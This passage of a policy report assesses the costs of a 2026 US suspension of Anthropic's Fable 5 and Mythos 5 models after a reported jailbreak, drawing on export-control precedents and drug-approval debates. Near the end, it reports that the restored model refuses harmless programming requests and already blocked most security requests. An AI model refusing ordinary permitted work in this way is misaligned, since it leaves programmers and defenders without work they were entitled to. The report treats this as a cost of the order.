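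It is hard to establish how often the test has ended a control, but the text of the rules suggests that the test is rarely used. In June 2026 the list of rival countries still included Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, which joined NATO in 2004. The rules also create a faster licensing procedure for products that friendly countries can buy elsewhere, but the list of eligible products is empty. Exporters complained most about foreign competitors in encryption, which has been exempt from compulsory review since 1996. The government instead freed encryption by changing its policy.

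The foreign availability test has ended at least one control on chipmaking equipment. In 2015 the Commerce Department found that China could get comparable plasma etching machines, which carve circuits into silicon, without buying American ones, and it lifted the control. In 2022 it again restricted American equipment for China's most advanced chip factories, under a new rule with a different purpose, so winning a foreign availability case does not protect an exporter permanently.

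The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) licenses American companies that photograph the Earth from orbit, and since 2020 its conditions have depended on what others already sell. A company whose pictures are much like those available from foreign suppliers faces the fewest conditions. If only other American companies sell similar pictures, the government can also order the company to limit its operations in a crisis. A company with a capability that nobody else sells may face additional temporary restrictions. In 2023 NOAA announced that it had removed 39 of these temporary restrictions.

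Under the export rules, a company must prove that a control no longer works, while under the imagery rules a restriction on a new capability expires unless officials extend it. The second approach suits a fast-moving product better. Anthropic's claim in June that a Chinese model could find the same software flaws as Fable 5 amounted to a claim of foreign availability. A four-month assessment of that claim would have helped the company little, because the order lasted nineteen days.

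## Has anyone assessed these effects for AI, and how could it be done?

Public bodies eventually estimated what the older controls had cost, although this took eight years for satellites. There seems to be no public official estimate yet of what the 2026 AI limits cost or how they affected competition. The main government documents contain none, and the administration is withholding records that outsiders would need to make their own estimates.

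### What governments have published

The 2 June executive order, as published in the Federal Register, does not require a cost estimate, set a review date or provide for a later evaluation. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a July briefing for members of Congress, does not estimate the order's costs to developers or customers. It notes that the order relies on existing budgets and that the Treasury had not specifically requested 2027 funding for the security clearinghouse it must run.

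Export law sets a higher standard, at least on paper. American policy, as quoted in Counsel Stack's *Statement of policy*, is to use export controls "only after full consideration of the impact on the economy", a phrase Congress had already used in a 1979 act (GovInfo). The 2018 law's section on emerging technologies (also on GovInfo) goes further by requiring officials to consider a technology's development abroad, how controls would affect its development in the United States, and whether controls would stop it from spreading, all before they identify it for control. They must also invite public comment.

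The provision that Commerce cited in June allows interim controls on technologies identified in this way. Commerce cannot have completed the procedure for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in the three days between their release and its order, though it might argue that it had already identified some broader category of AI. Officials may also have considered the economic impact privately, since the policy does not require them to publish anything.

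Protect Democracy, a nonprofit group, asked in August for information about the voluntary framework, the participating companies and the legal basis, and sued on 1 September to obtain it, according to Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*. The government soon released 132 pages, which revealed the framework only "very partly", according to Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. On 30 October it withheld all 30 records covered by a narrower request, including a seven-page document containing the framework itself. It did so despite a September agreement with the group, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The group had not asked for impact estimates, so we cannot tell from the refusal whether officials made any.

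Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) reports that the government's index describes 28 of the 30 withheld records as messages to AI developers, dated 25 June to 17 September, that identify trusted partners cleared for early access to a covered model. This supports what CNBC's anonymous sources said in July about officials choosing customers, but it does not show whether officials ever refused one. The government says it derived the names from confidential customer lists. Without the names, outsiders cannot compare approved firms with excluded ones, as Mosk did for the companies Anthropic had announced.

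In *The Many Open Questions*, an article in the law journal Lawfare, Conner (2026) describes the result as a de facto licensing system and lists open questions, including which models the framework covers and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. In his earlier article for the Center for American Progress, he argued that no single step had created a licence, but that officials now set the standards, choose the early users and decide when a model can go on sale. An assessment would need answers to his questions, because a developer that does not know the threshold cannot tell whether its next model faces a 30-day wait, and an economist cannot count the developers affected.

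European and British authorities have mostly assessed models rather than limits on them. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them for serious risks and report incidents. Powers to enforce it took effect in August. Germany plans an AI security institute, which LawAI says seems to have a mandate centred on cybersecurity. Britain's AI Security Institute measures what models can do. The European Commission published an impact assessment with its 2021 proposal for the AI Act, but legislators added the rules on general-purpose models later.

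### The standard tools

American agencies normally have to assess the costs and benefits of a new rule that is likely to affect the economy by $100 million or more a year. A regulatory impact assessment starts with a baseline of what would happen without the rule. The agency then estimates how the rule and its main alternatives would change that baseline, and for whom.

An assessment also has to separate real costs from transfers, in which one party gains what another loses. Suppose a customer pays 100 for work from Fable 5 that the customer values at 150. During the suspension, the customer pays a rival 90 for work it values at 120. Anthropic's sales fall by 100, but the customer is only 20 worse off, and the rival has gained 90 in sales.

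These requirements did not apply in June. The president's order was not an agency rule, and Commerce's letter bound a single company. Congress has also exempted most export controls from the usual rulemaking procedures.

The OECD publishes a checklist for finding rules that could harm competition. Officials consider whether a rule limits the number or range of suppliers, their ability or incentive to compete, or the choices and information available to customers. If it limits any of these, they should study the rule more fully and look for a less restrictive way to achieve its purpose.

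The June measures would have needed a fuller study for several reasons. The Commerce order stopped one supplier, but not its rivals, from selling its best products, and customers lost access to them. Because the framework is secret, customers lack information about who can buy what. The executive order also directed agencies to design the framework "with AI developers". The OECD treats rules that an industry helps to write as a warning sign, because established firms may write them to suit themselves. A less restrictive option would have been to give Anthropic a few days to block the reported jailbreak, and to suspend the models only if it failed. Whether that would have been safe enough depends on how dangerous the jailbreak was.

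A review date requires officials to decide again once they have evidence, but promised studies often don't appear. Companies made 85 commitments to run follow-up studies on drugs approved in 2008 and had fulfilled 26 of them five years later, according to a count cited in *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024).

Officials are well placed to evaluate access lists because they know which firms joined and when. If firms joined in batches, officials could compare those admitted first with those admitted later. The comparison would be stronger if officials admitted equally qualified applicants in random order. They would not have to publish any firm's name. The study of suppliers to blacklisted Chinese companies, for example, relied partly on confidential bank records and reported only the overall results.

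### The nineteen-day suspension as a worked case

An assessment of the June suspension needs at least five lines, and public data can fill none of them completely.

| Line | What public data can fill | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Direct loss | A rough range for Anthropic's lost sales, $135 million to $370 million | Daily sales by model, customers' own losses |
| Diverted demand | Use of rival models on OpenRouter | Rivals' sales, foreign customers' later contracts |
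| Foreign availability | Test scores for some rival models | A comparison using the reported jailbreak |
| Excluded defenders | A ceiling of about 300 delayed flaw disclosures at 13 large firms | Who lost access, and any attacks that followed |
| Reversibility | The dates when access returned | The cost of the new filter, lasting loss of trust |

The range for direct loss comes from Anthropic's revenue and Fable 5's share of customer spending. Anthropic's annualised revenue was $47 billion in May, or about $2.4 billion over the nineteen-day suspension. Fable 5 later accounted for about 11% of what companies using Ramp spent on Anthropic's products. If its share would have been the same in June, the suspension removed about $270 million of Fable sales, or about $370 million using July's annualised revenue of $65 billion. But many customers went back to Anthropic's older models. If they spent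 half as much on those as they would have spent on Fable, Anthropic lost $135 million to $185 million. Ramp's customers may not be typical, and a model that had been on sale for three days might not have reached 11% so quickly. Anthropic could make a better estimate from its own sales records.

Lost work inside the company is harder to value. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, argue that the ban locked most American developers' engineers out of their own best models, because up to 70% of technical staff at the leading companies are foreign-born. That overstates the effect, because many foreign-born engineers are citizens or lawful residents. The order did not count either group as foreign nationals, according to the Harvard Law Review.

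OpenRouter's records show no visible shift in demand to Zhipu's models until GLM-5.2 arrived. Graylin and Rosenwasser see a wider reaction, citing an open model from Rio de Janeiro's city government and one from the Japanese company Sakana, which advertised it as free from "the risk of export controls". The advertising may well have been a response, but the developers must have begun work on these models before 12 June. Graylin and Rosenwasser also mention national models in Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, but these have used China's Qwen since 2025.

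The larger worry is that foreign customers will rely less on American models from now on. Tech Policy Press predicted that few foreign businesses would be comfortable depending on models that someone can cut off overnight. This prediction can be tested, although the data are private. As with reactor fuel in the 1970s, the best evidence would be new contract terms, such as a right to cancel if the US government restricts a model.

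Foreign availability would have been the easiest item to assess at the time. Officials could have checked Anthropic's claim about the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 by giving it and the jailbroken Fable 5 the same code. According to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, the government instead relied on verbal evidence, and no expert-led evaluation was reported. Even if Kimi had matched Fable 5 at finding minor flaws, that would not have shown that Chinese models were as good at serious attacks, and later tests suggest they were not.

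The legal test of foreign availability is also too narrow for this case because it counts only non-American suppliers. During the suspension, foreigners could still buy OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was better than GLM-5.2 at writing attacks. An assessment should count every supplier that the order did not restrict.

Mosk estimates that access to Mythos Preview led to 36 more disclosures per firm each month. At that rate, excluding 13 firms for nineteen days would have prevented at most about 300 disclosures. The true loss was probably far smaller, since at least some organisations kept the preview version, and the government let American infrastructure companies have Mythos 5 back after two weeks. The calculation leaves out small defenders. The executive order names rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as possible users of covered models, but it is unknown how many had access to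 lose. Fable 5, the version they could buy, already blocked most security requests.

Some effects of the June order were harder to reverse than the order itself. The Cato Institute points out that Fable 5 came back with safeguards that limit its abilities and switch users to weaker models more often. The order therefore still affects programmers whose harmless requests the model now refuses. Anthropic could estimate this effect by counting the extra refusals and subtracting an estimate of how many it would have added anyway after learning of the jailbreak.

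A full assessment would weigh these costs against the harm that the suspension prevented, which nobody can observe. When agencies can't measure a benefit, they can calculate how large it would have to be to justify the costs. If the suspension cost the economy $200 million and a serious attack using the jailbreak would have cost $10 billion, the order was worthwhile if it lowered the chance of such an attack by more than two percentage points. Officials and Anthropic could then argue about whether the reduction was that large, which would depend on what the jailbreak could do.

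### How far the older cases carry over

The methods used to assess the older controls apply to AI better than the results do. A supplier that loses a reactor order loses decades of fuel sales, while an AI customer can switch in a day and switch back when a better model appears. Demand should therefore move faster than it did for nuclear fuel, but a month-long shift is weaker evidence about the next ten years. Assessments of AI restrictions also need to be quick. The 1995 encryption study took longer than the five months between Fable 5 and Fable 5.2, so an equally long study of Fable 5 would have described a model that Anthropic had already replaced.

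Graylin and Rosenwasser contrast AI models with enriched uranium, which a government can physically contain. The contrast is clearest for open-weight models. A closed model is easier to control than uranium in one respect, because the developer can end access immediately, while an exporter cannot easily recover fuel it has shipped. But someone could steal a closed model's weights, even if the developer never released the model. By contrast, Carpenter and Ezell note that a failed drug usually sits harmlessly on the shelf. A regulator worried about theft might therefore want to require approval for training a model as well as for selling it. Refusing approval for training would stop investment before the developer had earned anything.

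The restricted product is also hard to define. A drug regulator approves a molecule that is the same in every pill. In June the government treated Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as separate products, although only their safeguards differed. Customers can change a model further by training it on their own data or connecting it to other software. If each change counts as a new product, the rules may apply to thousands of small companies. If none does, a developer could get approval for a weak version and strengthen it later.

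Drug regulators can also measure risk better. They know which harms to look for, such as liver damage, and trials on many patients give them usable probabilities. Carpenter and Ezell compare testing AI models to stress tests of financial institutions, in which examiners can check only the scenarios they have thought of. Stress tests before the 2008 crisis did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. This uncertainty affects estimates of the benefits of restricting AI access much more than estimates of the costs, since lost sales are as easy to count for a model as for a medicine.

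### Should AI have drug-style approval?

Carpenter and Ezell define approval regulation as mandatory testing combined with a government veto based on the results. They think the greatest obstacles to using it for AI are enforcement and the lack of established measures of catastrophic risk. A strict regime in one country could also drive development to another. They do not conclude that approval is impossible, because drug regulation took most of a century to develop. The American law of 1906 gave the government no veto over most medicines. The United States introduced review before sale in the 1930s and required proof of effectiveness in 1962. Europe moved towards this stricter American approach, so competition between countries did not simply weaken the rules.

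They also suggest that approval may work best in an industry with few firms, because a regulator can watch them more easily. Large developers can also afford the testing and reporting. A government could therefore come to find a concentrated AI market convenient, even if it never intended to create one. Since developers need approval for each new model, they have a reason to stay on good terms with officials, even when a particular request isn't binding.

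The Cato Institute opposes drug-style approval for AI but considers the current process worse in some ways. Under a formal regime, Congress would define the regulator's powers, and the regulator would have to publish its reasons and allow appeals. Anthropic instead had to negotiate privately, and nobody outside knows what made its models too dangerous or what made them safe enough. The institute also claims companies that refuse the voluntary tests will probably face retaliation. The June case is weak evidence for that, because by the institute's account Anthropic said it had worked with officials to test the model.

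Some who favour review before release criticise the June order on similar grounds. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls it the worst version of a licensing regime, partly because the government acted after customers had begun to use the model. Review before release avoids that disruption, though customers then wait for a product they might safely have used. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* is more positive about the executive order, because officials could use the order's classified test to identify when a model crosses a dangerous threshold. A mandatory regime would need such a test, but this threshold is secret, and developers need to know roughly where a threshold is to plan for it.

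Graylin and Rosenwasser answer the claim that review would slow the industry by pointing to China, where more than 700 generative AI models had passed through compulsory filing by the end of 2025. This shows that review before release can coexist with rapid progress, but it may still have slowed the industry, because nobody knows how many models Chinese companies would have released without it. Graylin and Rosenwasser also note that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, endorsed drug-style testing in June, with government power to block unsafe releases. His support is some evidence in favour of the idea, since the government could block his own products, but the rules might also favour a company of Anthropic's size.

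The Center for American Progress wants Congress to consider a temporary power to restrict models, with compulsory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override. Congress could also require officials to estimate the market effects of a restriction. If they had to finish the estimate before acting, they could not respond to a dangerous jailbreak within days. They could instead publish it within 30 days of acting, although the June suspension lasted less than 30 days.
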